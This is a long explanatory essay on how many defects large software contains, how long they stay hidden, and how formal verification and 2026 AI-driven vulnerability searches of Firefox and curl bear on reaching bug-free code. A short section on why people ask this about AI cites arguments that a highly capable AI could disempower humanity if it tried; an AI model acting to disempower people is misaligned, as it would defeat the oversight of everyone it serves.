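# How long it would take to produce bug-free software, and what is known about defect rates

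## What does "bug-free" mean, and why ask how long it takes?

A software bug, or defect, is a mistake in a program that can make it behave in unintended ways. Large programs normally contain many. Programmers look for them by running the program, reading it and, more rarely, proving theorems about it. Bug-free software would have no defects. How long it takes to produce depends on the size of the program, who does the work, and what "bug-free" means. The term has several senses, and some take far less work to achieve than others.

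### Mistakes, defects and failures

Binary search is a method for finding a value in a sorted list: compare the value with the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain it, and repeat on what remains. Programmers learn it early, and a version in the language Java takes seventeen lines. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a defect in the version that he himself had written for Java's standard library. It sits in the line that computes the middle position:

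`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Here `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still in play. On paper the line is plainly right. But a Java integer of this type cannot exceed 2,147,483,647 (2^31 − 1), and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Take a list of 1,073,741,825 entries and search for the last one. Positions start at 0, so the search arrives at a point where `low` and `high` are both 1,073,741,824. Their sum is one more than the limit. It wraps to −2,147,483,648, half of that is −1,073,741,824, no entry has a negative position, and the program breaks off. With one entry fewer, the same search works. (Bloch puts the threshold at 2^30 entries, which by this arithmetic is itself off by one.)

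The human mistake was to treat the machine's integers as if they were the unlimited ones of ordinary arithmetic, and it left a defect in the code. A failure is an occasion on which a running program behaves wrongly. Nobody reported a failure from this defect until somebody searched a long enough list, about nine years later by Bloch's account. Until then it was a latent defect, one in released code that nobody has yet found. One defect may cause many failures or none. A user with short lists will never see this one, but a company that searches billion-entry lists all day could hit it constantly.

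Researchers define "error" differently. López-Martín (2019), in *Software Defect Density Analysis*, uses it for a human action that causes a defect. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, use "fault" for the underlying cause, which includes defects in code, and "error" for the bad internal state that follows, such as the negative middle position above. They point out that many of these bad states never reach the outside of the system, so a defect can be active without any user noticing. This is one reason engineers measure defects and failures separately. López-Martín, for example, lists defects per unit of program size and failures per hour of use as different measures.

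### Four senses of "bug-free"

Someone who calls a program bug-free may mean any of these:

1. Nobody has found a defect in it. This depends on how hard and how long people have looked. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, whose project data López-Martín analysed, counts the defects of a program's first month in use. On that count Java's binary search had none.
2. It does not fail in the use that people expect to make of it. Java's binary search met this standard too, for a while. Bloch remarks that a list of a billion entries was inconceivable in the 1980s and common at Google by 2006. The code had stayed the same and the expected use had changed.
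3. It never deviates from its specification, a statement of what a program should do, against which people can judge it correct or not. For binary search that might read: given any sorted list and any value, return a position where the value occurs, or a negative number if it occurs nowhere. By this standard the Java code was wrong from the first day.
4. It never deviates from what people wanted. Suppose the list is 5, 7, 7, 7, 9 and a programmer wants the first 7. Java's routine returns the middle one, because any match satisfies the specification. The routine is correct and the programmer still has a program that does the wrong thing.

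People can prove that a program meets its specification if the specification is written in a formal language. The program and the specification then both have exact meanings, so the claim that they agree for every permitted input is a mathematical statement. No such proof can show that the program does what people wanted, because a wish is not an exact statement. The programmer above could improve the specification by adding "the first position", but whether the new version captures the wish is still a matter of judgement, which people settle by asking each other and trying the program out.

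Avižienis and colleagues include this gap in their definition of a failure, under which a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The gap is common in practice. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), formal methods specialists have regularly pointed out that requirements written in ordinary language are imprecise, so software can meet them and still not perform as expected. Formal specifications are more precise, but many practitioners find them hard to write.

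Specifications can also be wrong. During a public dispute with the firm Cryspen, Symbolic Software (2026) claimed to have found an incorrect specification in Cryspen's formally verified cryptographic library, though this is only one side's account. Even toy programs attract this kind of complaint. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from programmer Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, discusses a critic's conclusion that most, if not all, of a collection of verified versions of "leftpad", a trivial text-padding function, have bugs.

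### Testing, inspection and proof

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the output with what it should be. It takes little effort and is good at finding defects that appear often, but passing a test proves little. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, presented a series of faulty versions, and a single failing case was enough to show that each was wrong. For the sixth version, readers had to give an argument for why it was correct. Tests could supply that argument only by covering every input, which Bloch calls seldom feasible. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. For programs that do several things at once, Bloch thinks exhaustive testing is practically impossible, since the tests would also have to cover every internal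 state.

In a code inspection, people other than the author read the code and look for mistakes. A careful reader can check whether the sum in the middle-position line could grow too large, a problem that tests on short lists would never reveal. But the reader has to think to check. The same defect went undetected for two decades in *Programming Pearls*, a textbook in which the computer scientist Jon Bentley used binary search to teach careful reasoning about programs. The National Academies nonetheless expect human review to remain essential, including for code that AI tools write. Static analysers automate part of the reading by scanning code for vulnerabilities.

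Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof. The main step for binary search is to show that, on every pass, the value lies between `low` and `high` if it is in the list at all. This is true at the start because the two positions span the whole list. If the middle entry is smaller than the value, every earlier entry is also too small, because the list is sorted, so the program can safely move `low` past the middle. If the middle entry is larger, the program can move `high` below it for the same reason. Each pass also shortens the span, so the search must end, either by finding the value or with nothing left between `low` and `high`, in which case the value is not in the list. This short argument covers every possible sorted list. It establishes functional correctness, which means that the program computes what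 its specification says for every permitted input, a stronger property than never crashing.

For a real program, such an argument can run to many thousands of lines. People write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Bentley had also proved his binary search correct, but on paper, and he missed the defect. He assumed that the line sets the middle position to the average of the other two, which is not always true of 32-bit integers. A proof assistant with an accurate model of the machine's integers would have rejected that step. If it had modeled integers as unlimited, the assumption would have been true in the model, and the proof assistant would have accepted the proof despite the defect.

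The model of the integers is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything a proof assumes without proving, such as the hardware model, the proof checker and any unverified code the program relies on. Computer Things' *Formal Methods can't fix everything and that's okay* addresses a reader's worry that verified software on top of an unverified operating system amounts to proofs built on flawed axioms. A user therefore learns little from the phrase "formally verified" alone. Bhargavan (2026), who gives Cryspen's side of the dispute in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, accepts that a verification claim must state what the proof covers, against which specification, and what it assumes.

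### Effort and calendar time

A person-year is the work that one person does in a year. It measures effort, which is a poor guide to how long a project lasts. López-Martín names effort and duration as separate quantities that project planners try to predict. Ten person-years can mean one person working for ten years or ten people working for one year, but only if the work can be divided evenly. Often it can't, because nobody can finish a proof about a component while its specification keeps changing, and newcomers have to learn a program before they can help with it.

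Some delays involve no labour. The defect in Java's binary search surfaced after about nine years because a user's program broke, not after nine years of searching. The repair was one line, but Bloch had to replace the C and C++ version in February 2008, some twenty months after publishing it, because a reader had noticed that the C standard did not guarantee that it would work.

An undated blog post, *Why software has bugs*, argues that the arrival of correct software depends mainly on economics, since the techniques already exist and people will use them once somebody is willing to pay. This is plausible for the labour but less so for the waiting, because money can't easily buy nine years of other people using the software in unforeseen ways.

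### Why people ask this about AI

Programmers can usually live with defects because they can fix the code and run it again. A few projects do not allow this. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which left the engineers with no way to send a correction. Yudkowsky holds that building an AI far more capable than people is the same kind of project.

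In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) places the first critical try at the point where AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He adds that people can learn from lesser failures before then, and that engineers sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. An earlier forum post, *Learning to get things right first time* (owencb, 2015), proposed training programmers to write bug-free code as practice for building AI systems that must be right from the start. Commenters objected that the specification would be the hard part.

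People disagree about whether an AI system has to be free of defects. But if it must be right before its first high-stakes use, the work of removing its defects has to start early enough to finish by then. How early depends on the calendar time the work takes, which adding people shortens only to the extent that the work can be divided among them.

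## How many defects does large industrial software contain?

The time it takes to remove defects depends partly on how many there are, but nobody can count undiscovered defects. Engineers instead publish defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of source code (KLOC), found over a stated period by a stated method. Published figures for released software range from a few hundredths of a defect per KLOC to nearly 50. Some of that variation comes from differences in software quality, and much of it comes from differences in how people counted defects.

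### Published densities

The best-known figure comes from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. According to the 2004 passage, quoted in Bugayenko's lecture slides *Defects Density*, delivered software averages about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Projects with a tenth as many are rare, and projects with ten times as many probably never get finished. McConnell adds that Microsoft saw 10 to 20 defects per KLOC during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product. The passage gives no observation period or counting method, so it is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

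Shah (2014), in *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, compared the rule with published data. Shah searched 3,774 papers and kept the 19 that gave defect densities after release or enough data to compute them, which yielded 110 projects. Shah dropped one outlier with 120 defects per KLOC. The other 109 had a mean of 7.47 defects per KLOC and a median of 4.3, and 89 of them fell inside McConnell's range. Two older estimates that Shah cites, Akiyama's of about 23 per KLOC and Chulani's of 12, also fall inside it. The rule therefore describes most of the projects that researchers have written about, but it is harder to know whether it describes most software, because companies choose what to release to researchers.

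In 2000 Fenton and Ohlsson published an unusually complete count of the defects in two releases of a telephone switching system, the software that connects calls. They sampled 140 modules (separately maintained pieces of the program) from one release and 246 from the next, and recorded the defects found at each stage of testing. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) reports that testing before release found 6.09 defects per thousand lines of code in the earlier release and 5.97 in the later one. Tests at customers' sites and the first year of operation together found another 0.27 and 0.63 respectively. So testing before release had found 96% and 90% of the defects known after a year of operation. McConnell's Microsoft figures imply a similar share, 95 to 98%.

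Two groups repeated Fenton and Ohlsson's study. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, studied three telecommunications projects that developed consumer products, mostly in C. Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied five releases of the software in Ericsson's mobile switching centres. Both groups found lower defect densities before release than Fenton and Ohlsson had.

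Windows Server 2003 may be the largest system that anyone has studied in this way, but its defect density is unpublished. Nagappan and Ball's *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* used Microsoft's defect counts for 44.97 million lines of code, divided among 2,465 binaries (compiled program files). The paper plots the densities without numbers on the axes, to protect proprietary data. It does report what predicts the density, which is relevant to the question of size below.

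In 2001 Chou and colleagues ran static analysers over the kernel of Linux, an open-source operating system, and found many defects, especially in drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware. About ten years later Palix and colleagues repeated the analysis, looking for a dozen kinds of defect, such as mishandled locks and the use of an address that points to nothing. For all but one kind, they also counted the places where the defect could occur and reported the share that were faulty. Between 2004 and 2010 this share stayed under 1% in every part of the kernel. It tended to fall, because the number of defects held fairly steady while the kernel grew. But Heiser (2021), who reproduces a page of these results in *Formal Verification and seL4*, calls the rate of improvement disappointing, since a tool can find these defects automatically.

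In the table, the sizes of the telecommunications samples are estimates, calculated by dividing each sample's defect count by its defect density.

| Source | Software | What people counted | Defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell, in Bugayenko | Delivered software in general | Not stated | 1–25 |
| McConnell, in Bugayenko | Microsoft products | In-house testing | 10–20 |
| | | Released product | 0.5 |
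| Shah | 109 projects, mostly under 400 KLOC | All defects since first release | Median 4.3, range 0.05 to nearly 50 |
| Fenton and Ohlsson, in Galinac Grbac and colleagues | Two releases of a switching system, about 260 and 550 KLOC | Testing before release | 6.09 and 5.97 |
| | | Site tests and first year of use | 0.27 and 0.63 |
| Andersson and Runeson | Three consumer telecommunications projects, about 1,700 to 3,600 KLOC | Testing before release | 0.60–1.70 |
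| | | Site tests and first months of use | 0.03–0.07 |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | Five releases of a mobile switching system, about 600 to 2,400 KLOC | Testing before release | 1.06–3.47 |
| | | Site tests only | 0.20–0.83 |
| Nagappan and Ball | Windows Server 2003, 44,970 KLOC | Defects in the first service pack | Secret |
| Palix and colleagues, in Heiser | Linux kernel, 2004–2010 | Findings of a static analyser | No figure per KLOC; under 1% of possible places |

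### Why these figures do not share a scale

The consumer telecommunications projects may have been better than the median project in Shah's collection, but the hundredfold difference in the last column doesn't measure how much better.

Defect density depends partly on which lines are counted. Nagappan and Ball counted only executable lines, leaving out comments. Shah had to accept each project's own count, which may have included comments and blank lines. If a third of a program's lines are comments, leaving them out raises its measured density by half. Languages also differ in how much a line does. C projects in Shah's collection had a median of 7.9 defects per KLOC and Java projects 3.5, but the two groups also differed in other ways, since most of the C projects were commercial and more than half of the Java projects were open source. To avoid these problems, size can be measured in function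 points, which score a program by what it does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces. Capers Jones, a software consultant, published benchmarks of defects per function point from many commercial sources. Comparing those with the figures above would require converting between function points and lines, and the conversion depends on the language.

The defect rate also depends on which lines are counted. In February 2008 an update to Lucene, an open-source library for searching text, added 51 lines, and users and developers logged five defects against it. Dividing by the new lines gives 98 defects per KLOC. Shah's other method divides all the defects since the first release in the data by the size of the whole program, and gives 1.1. Shah suspects that the five defects existed before the update.

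That cumulative method counts every defect found so far, including those already repaired, so the measured density can rise for years while the program gets better. Lucene's density rose from 1.0 defects per KLOC in January 2008 to 10.8 in October 2012, because its code grew about two and a half times while its list of defects grew twenty-seven times.

Measured defect density also depends heavily on the stage at which people count. In the earlier release that Fenton and Ohlsson studied, the same code had a defect density 23 times higher before release than after. Even the three telecommunications studies, which were meant to measure the same things, stopped counting at different times: one after the first year of use, one after the first months, and one at the end of site testing.

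Defect counts also depend on what is counted as a defect. Galinac Grbac and colleagues excluded duplicate reports and reports that did not require a change to the source code. They also left out modules with no reported defects, which must raise their densities. Bugayenko lists six of his own open-source projects at 40 to 227 "issues" per KLOC, but issues include requests for new features as well as defects. Severity barely affects these figures, since a plain count gives a misaligned button the same weight as a crash that loses a customer's data.

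The biggest problem is probably that defect counts depend on how hard people looked. When researchers proved the small operating system kernel seL4 correct, they found 160 defects in 8,700 lines of C, after light testing had turned up only 16 in the whole project. That is about 18 per KLOC, but it doesn't show that seL4's programmers were worse than the people who wrote the telephone exchanges. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 web page that summarises Fenton and Ohlsson's study, calls a module's defect density before release worse than useless as a guide to its quality, because a high value is more likely to mean that people tested the module thoroughly than that it is poor.

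Fenton and Neil made this criticism more generally in *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*. Researchers had spent years fitting equations that predicted defects from a program's size and complexity. Fenton and Neil concluded that size and complexity alone could not predict defects accurately, and that the models did not explain how programmers introduced defects or how testers removed them. A bad program that was tested well may have as many known defects as a good program that was tested little, and an equation based on size treats them alike. Fenton and Neil also warned against Jones's proposal to convert defect densities into failure rates. Adams had found in 1984 that a small proportion of latent defects causes most failures, so a team could remove many defects and leave its users with nearly as many failures.

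Static analysers search for particular patterns, so they may miss a wrong calculation in tidy code. Heiser notes that such tools generally have to either warn about some correct code or miss some real defects. Some of the real defects they find will never cause a failure. The Linux figures are useful for comparing the kernel from one year to another, but they are not comparable with counts of complaints from telephone companies.

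Studies disagree about whether open-source or closed-source software has more defects per line of code. In Shah's collection, open-source projects averaged 4.66 defects per KLOC after release and closed-source projects averaged 8.6. But an earlier comparison by Mockus and colleagues, cited by Galinac Grbac and colleagues, found higher post-release defect densities in the open-source programs Apache and Mozilla than in five commercial telecommunications projects. Shah suggests that the closed-source group had a higher average because it contained more small projects, which tend to have higher densities. That can't explain much of the difference, because the shares of small projects were similar, at 82% of the closed-source group and 78% of the open-source group. Given the evidence above, the disagreement between the studies could easily come from differences in how they counted.

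### Program size

A larger program has more code in which defects can occur. Any forecast also depends on whether it has more defects per line, because most of the data come from programs far smaller than the ones people worry about.

In Shah's collection, larger programs had lower defect densities. The 88 projects under 400,000 lines had a median of 5.3 defects per KLOC, the 15 between 400,000 and two million lines had 2.8, and the five above two million had 0.4. Shah also fitted a straight line to the logarithms of density and size. Its slope was −0.341, so a program ten times as large would have a little under half the density (10^−0.341 ≈ 0.46) and about 4.6 times as many defects in total. The line explains only 22% of the variation, so individual projects vary widely around it.

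Shah attributes the low defect density of large projects to testing, which they have to take seriously and small projects often neglect. That is plausible. Alternatively, a very large program may contain a lot of code that hardly anyone runs, and defects in that code go unrecorded, which would make the density look lower than it is. Five projects are too few to show which explanation is right.

Researchers have argued for longer about how defect density varies with the size of the modules inside a program. Basili and Perricone reported in 1984 that larger modules had fewer defects per line. Later authors found that density fell with size and then rose again, and inferred that modules have an ideal size. Part of this pattern comes from dividing the number of defects by module size. Suppose every module has two defects, whatever its length. A module of 100 lines then has 20 defects per KLOC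 and a module of 1,000 lines has 2, so density falls as size increases even though size has no effect on the number of defects. Galinac Grbac and colleagues credit El Emam and colleagues with pointing this out, and Shape of Code's *Optimal function length* (2023) likewise attributes the U-shaped curves to a mathematical artifact.

The Ericsson data may contain the same illusion. In four of the five releases, modules of more than 20,000 lines had the lowest defect density of any size group, at 0.5 to 1.1 per KLOC, against 3.4 to 4.8 for modules under 5,000 lines. Galinac Grbac and colleagues saw no regular pattern across the groups. They included only modules with at least one reported defect, so any 200-line module in their data had a density of at least 5 per KLOC. The number of defects in a module correlated only weakly with its length, at 0.06 to 0.37.

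Nagappan and Ball tried to predict the defect density of each Windows binary. Plain totals, such as the number of lines and the number of lines that programmers had edited, accounted for about 5% of the variation. Proportions, such as the share of a binary's lines that programmers had edited and the share of its files that they had touched, accounted for 81%. This suggests that a million lines under daily revision are likely to contain more defects than a million lines that nobody has touched for years. It does not prove that editing causes defects, since people also edit code because it is defective.

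### A few bad modules

Defects tend to be concentrated in a small share of modules. In Fenton and Ohlsson's data, 20% of the modules contained 60% of the defects that testers found before release. Defects found after release were even more concentrated, with 10% of the modules containing all the known defects in the earlier release and 80% of those in the later one. Module length does not fully explain this, since the 10% of modules with all the post-release defects in the earlier release made up only 12% of the code.

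Both replications also found that defects cluster. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the worst fifth of the modules, which made up less than a third of the code, held 63 to 80% of the defects found before release and 58 to 81% of those found in site testing.

This helps a team that wants to remove most of the defects, provided that it can tell which modules are bad. It helps much less if the team wants to remove all of them. In the Ericsson releases, the last few post-release defects were scattered. A perfectly informed team would have had to search between 22 and 43% of the code to cover 80% of the post-release defects. To cover all of them, it would have had to search at least half of the code, and around 90% in three releases.

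Studies disagree about whether modules with many defects in testing also have many in use. In the two releases Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93% and 77% of the defects found before release were in modules with no known defects afterwards, possibly because testing had removed those modules' defects. Andersson and Runeson found much lower shares, 13 to 36%, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues found 2 to 26%. In both of these studies, modules that did badly in testing mostly did badly in use as well.

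Differences in testing effort could explain both results. Testers who spend extra time on a troublesome module may find nearly all its defects, but if they test every module equally, the troublesome one will still have the most defects left. Wu and colleagues found the same contradiction between two projects by the same developers and traced it to how much effort each project had put into review and testing. The effort data needed to settle the question for the telephone systems are missing.

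### One million lines

A program of one million lines (1,000 KLOC) has 10,000 defects at 10 defects per KLOC, 1,000 at 1 per KLOC, and 100 at 0.1 per KLOC.

The measured figures cover most of this span. Shah's projects of between 400,000 and two million lines had a median of 2.8 defects per KLOC, which would mean 2,800 defects in a million lines. The Ericsson releases had 0.20 to 0.83 per KLOC in site testing, or 200 to 830 defects. A planner can narrow the range only partly by using the company's own records, because the density at a given stage of testing varied by up to a factor of four between Ericsson's releases. These figures also count only the defects people found within some period, so the program would contain others that they had missed.

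Even at the lowest of the three densities, 0.1 defects per KLOC, a million-line program would have 100 expected defects. If defects occur independently and with the same chance on every line, the probability that a program has none is e^(−n), where n is the expected number. With 100 expected defects, that probability is about 4 in 10^44. For an even chance of having no defects, the expected number would have to fall to 0.69, which for a million lines is about 0.0007 per KLOC, some 140 times lower than 0.1. Real defects cluster, so more programs have none at a given average density than this calculation predicts, but nobody has measured how large the difference is for large programs.

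## How long do defects stay hidden, and are AI tools now finding the last of them?

People usually stop counting a program's defects within about a year of its release, but some defects stay hidden for decades. Much of the evidence on how long defects stay hidden concerns vulnerabilities, the defects that an attacker could exploit, because people record these more carefully than other defects. In 2026 AI models began finding vulnerabilities much faster than before, and programmers disagree about whether there are few left to find.

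### Defect lifetimes

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They combined the project's security page with four public databases to identify 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. For each one, they searched old versions of the source code by hand to find the first release that contained it. They used that release's date as the vulnerability's birth date, and the earliest date on which someone reported it or tried to repair it as its death date. When they were unsure of a birth date, they chose the earliest possible one, which may have made some vulnerabilities look older than they were.

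Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the first version in the study. Code from version 2.3 or earlier also made up 61% of the lines in the final version, so the vulnerability count doesn't show that the old code was worse than the new code. Half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to be found. The true median for all the vulnerabilities in version 2.3 must be longer, because any still undiscovered in November 2005 had already lasted seven and a half years.

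Ozment and Schechter could not estimate a half-life for OpenBSD's vulnerabilities, because a half-life requires that people find a constant fraction of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, and the data did not follow that pattern. Eric Rescorla had earlier assumed that pattern for other systems and obtained half-lives between 10 months and 3.5 years.

The rate of discovery in OpenBSD's old code fell from 58 vulnerabilities in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the reports and estimated that people had found 68% of the old vulnerabilities by the end, which would leave about 42. Only this one of the seven models they tried fitted acceptably, so the estimate is fragile. The decline was uneven. About five years into the study, people found only two old vulnerabilities in each of two successive six-month periods, and then seven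 in the next.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They counted about 20 vulnerabilities discovered per year during the original study period and about 8 per year afterwards. They concluded that OpenBSD and the web browser Firefox had both become more secure with age, but that developers were not necessarily writing more secure new code.

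Shi and colleagues also illustrate how uncertain the ages are. They traced the lines that each repair changed back to the releases that had introduced them. The lines came from a single release for only 38% of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities and 44% of Firefox's. In one OpenBSD case, the repair deleted a 64-line function. Sixty-three of the lines dated from version 6.2 and the other from version 4.5, seventeen releases earlier.

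The largest recent measurement covers defects of all kinds in the Linux kernel. Linux developers who repair a defect often tag the repair with the earlier change that caused it. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, a post on a venture fund's blog, Qu (2026) used these tags to measure the lifetimes of about 125,000 defects. The defects lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. About 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two activities overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average.

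Qu also found that developers had fixed 69% of the known defects from 2022 within a year, compared with none of the 1,033 from 2010, and called this real progress. Some of it may be, but the figure of zero is hard to believe. Probably few developers used the tags in 2010, so there is no record of the defects they fixed quickly. Even over the whole period, only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix carry a tag. The data also exclude defects that nobody has found yet, so the average times that defects stay hidden are probably too low.

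### The search of Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had spent decades looking for vulnerabilities in the browser. Its engineers reviewed the code, ran static analysers, and used fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash). In 2025 they fixed 17 to 31 security bugs a month, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison transcribed from Mozilla's chart.

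Early in 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for defects. The model went through nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* (2026) classes 22 of the defects as security-sensitive, 14 of them high-severity, and another 90 as ordinary bugs. Mozilla inferred that widely used software probably had a substantial backlog of defects that such tools could now find. Anthropic found more than 500 previously unknown flaws across open-source projects, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

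Mozilla then built its own search system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In essence, Mozilla told the model that a given part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. The model could run its tests and discard any suspected bug it could not reproduce. This solved the main problem with Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models had raised too many false alarms for engineers to check.

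The engineers started with Opus 4.6 and later switched to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases these ratings on symptoms such as particular kinds of memory error and generally doesn't check whether an attack would work, so not all of the 180 have been shown to be exploitable. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

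One of the defects that the AI system found had been in the code for 20 years, and another for 15. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, resembled the defect in Java's binary search. A web page could overflow a 16-bit number by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that defects are finite and that people will soon be able to find them all. His team had seen no category of vulnerability that human experts could find and Mythos Preview could not. The model had also found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. Holley took this as a sign that future models will not uncover stranger kinds of vulnerability, since people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about it. He went further in a Wired interview, quoted in Jacobs's *Mozilla uses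 Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* (2026), where he claimed that automated techniques could now cover, as far as Mozilla could tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs".

Firefox, like any program, has a finite number of defects, but that doesn't mean anyone is close to finding them all. Holley's evidence is about kinds of defect, and a searcher who can recognise every kind may still miss many instances. Mozilla's experience suggests this. After fixing the first set of bugs from Anthropic, its engineers used the same model, Opus 4.6, in their new system to search the browser again and found many more vulnerabilities. The number they found therefore depended on how people used the model as well as on how capable it was.

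Other methods were still finding vulnerabilities. People outside Mozilla reported 41 of the bugs it fixed in April, and techniques such as fuzzing found roughly 37 more. This suggests the AI search was incomplete, although the searches overlapped in time, so the other methods may simply have found some of these bugs first. In May Mozilla's engineers were more cautious than Holley had been, writing that they had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs and that their scans still concentrated on selected files and functions.

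People found more Firefox vulnerabilities later in 2026. In October, the Brazilian technology site TecStudio reported 167 security fixes in Firefox 159 and credited OpenAI's tools with finding the flaws (*Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes (*GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). The two counts may include some of the same flaws.

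Such counts are hard to compare over time. Firefox 150's security advisory had only 41 entries because Mozilla had bundled 316 internally discovered bugs into three of them. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). A count of 167 fixes is about four times the 41 entries, but only about half the 316 bundled bugs. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, so each release has less time to accumulate fixes.

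The age of the newly found vulnerabilities would be more informative than their number. If the 81 were already in the code when Mythos Preview searched it in the spring, that search missed them, and Holley was wrong about what the tools of the time could cover. If developers introduced them afterwards, his claim could still be right.

### Stenberg's two tests

Daniel Stenberg created curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (April 2026), he proposed judging whether a project is approaching zero defects by the age of the vulnerabilities people find and the rate at which developers fix bugs. He plotted both for curl and saw neither starting to fall. He concluded that curl was not close to zero defects, but warned that a single project is very weak evidence.

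The age test works because once people have found all the old defects, they can only find new ones. If they keep finding ten-year-old vulnerabilities, every earlier search in those ten years missed them, and the latest search probably missed some too.

But the average age of defects at discovery can stay high while a project is making good progress. A better tool first finds defects from the backlog, so the average may rise before it falls. In Linux, the defects fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for the full history. Qu attributes the difference to old defects finally being found. Stenberg's measure falls even more slowly, because it averages over all the vulnerabilities ever found in curl. If a project has recorded 200 vulnerabilities with an average age of seven years, and the next 20 are all brand new, the average falls only to 6.4 years.

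The average age of defects when they are found can also fall while many old ones remain. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers add it to Firefox. That should catch new defects within days and bring the average down, even if nobody finds another old one. The age test also can't detect defects that every current tool misses. Before 2026, a project whose tools found only recent vulnerabilities might have passed the test and still contained many of the kind that Mythos Preview later found in Firefox.

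As defects become scarcer, the same amount of searching will find fewer of them, so the rate of bug fixes should fall. But the rate, like defect density, also depends on how hard people look, and as Ozment and Schechter point out, vulnerability reports do not record that effort. Firefox's monthly fixes rose from about 20 to 423 because people had found a better way to search. A fall in the rate could mean that people had lost interest in searching. The rate may also stay level because developers are already fixing bugs as fast as they can while the queue of unfixed bugs grows.

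Stenberg recognises some of this and wonders whether the rate of fixes will rise before it falls. By April, neither test had shown any sign that curl's defects were running out, but the tools had been powerful for only a few months, and a project partway through clearing its backlog would produce the same graphs.

The rate test would be more informative if it counted only defects in code that existed at a fixed date, as Ozment and Schechter did, so that new code couldn't add to the count. If the count fell while people searched at least as hard with better tools, that would be good evidence that the old defects were running out, or at least those the tools could find.

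### Why a finite stock can last

The rate of discovery can fall sharply while many defects remain, even when nobody adds any code. Suppose a program has 1,000 defects. Half are easy to find, and each year people find half of the easy ones that are left. The other 500 are hard to find and have a half-life of 20 years. People find about 267 defects in the first year and 12 in the eleventh. That 95% fall could suggest that few defects are left, but the program still has 354 at the start of the eleventh year.

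If a new tool then makes the hard defects easy to find, the count will jump. This may have happened to Firefox in April 2026. A mixture of easy and hard defects may also be why no single half-life fitted the OpenBSD data.

In practice, developers do add code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities in Ozment and Schechter's study, 53 entered the code after version 2.3. The new and altered code in version 2.4 had the highest density of any release, at 0.033 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, almost four times the density of the original code. That release added programs for encryption and secure connections, and Ozment and Schechter suspect that people examined them especially carefully.

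New code can keep the stock of defects from ever reaching zero. Suppose people remove half of the remaining defects each year and new code adds another 50. The stock will fall to 100 and stay there, because the new code replaces the 50 defects removed each year. Removing 90% a year would lower this level to about 56. Most of those 56 would be less than a year old, so the project would do well on Stenberg's age test while still having defects. To lower the level further, the developers would have to write less code or catch more of its defects before adding it. Mozilla hopes to do the latter by scanning each change.

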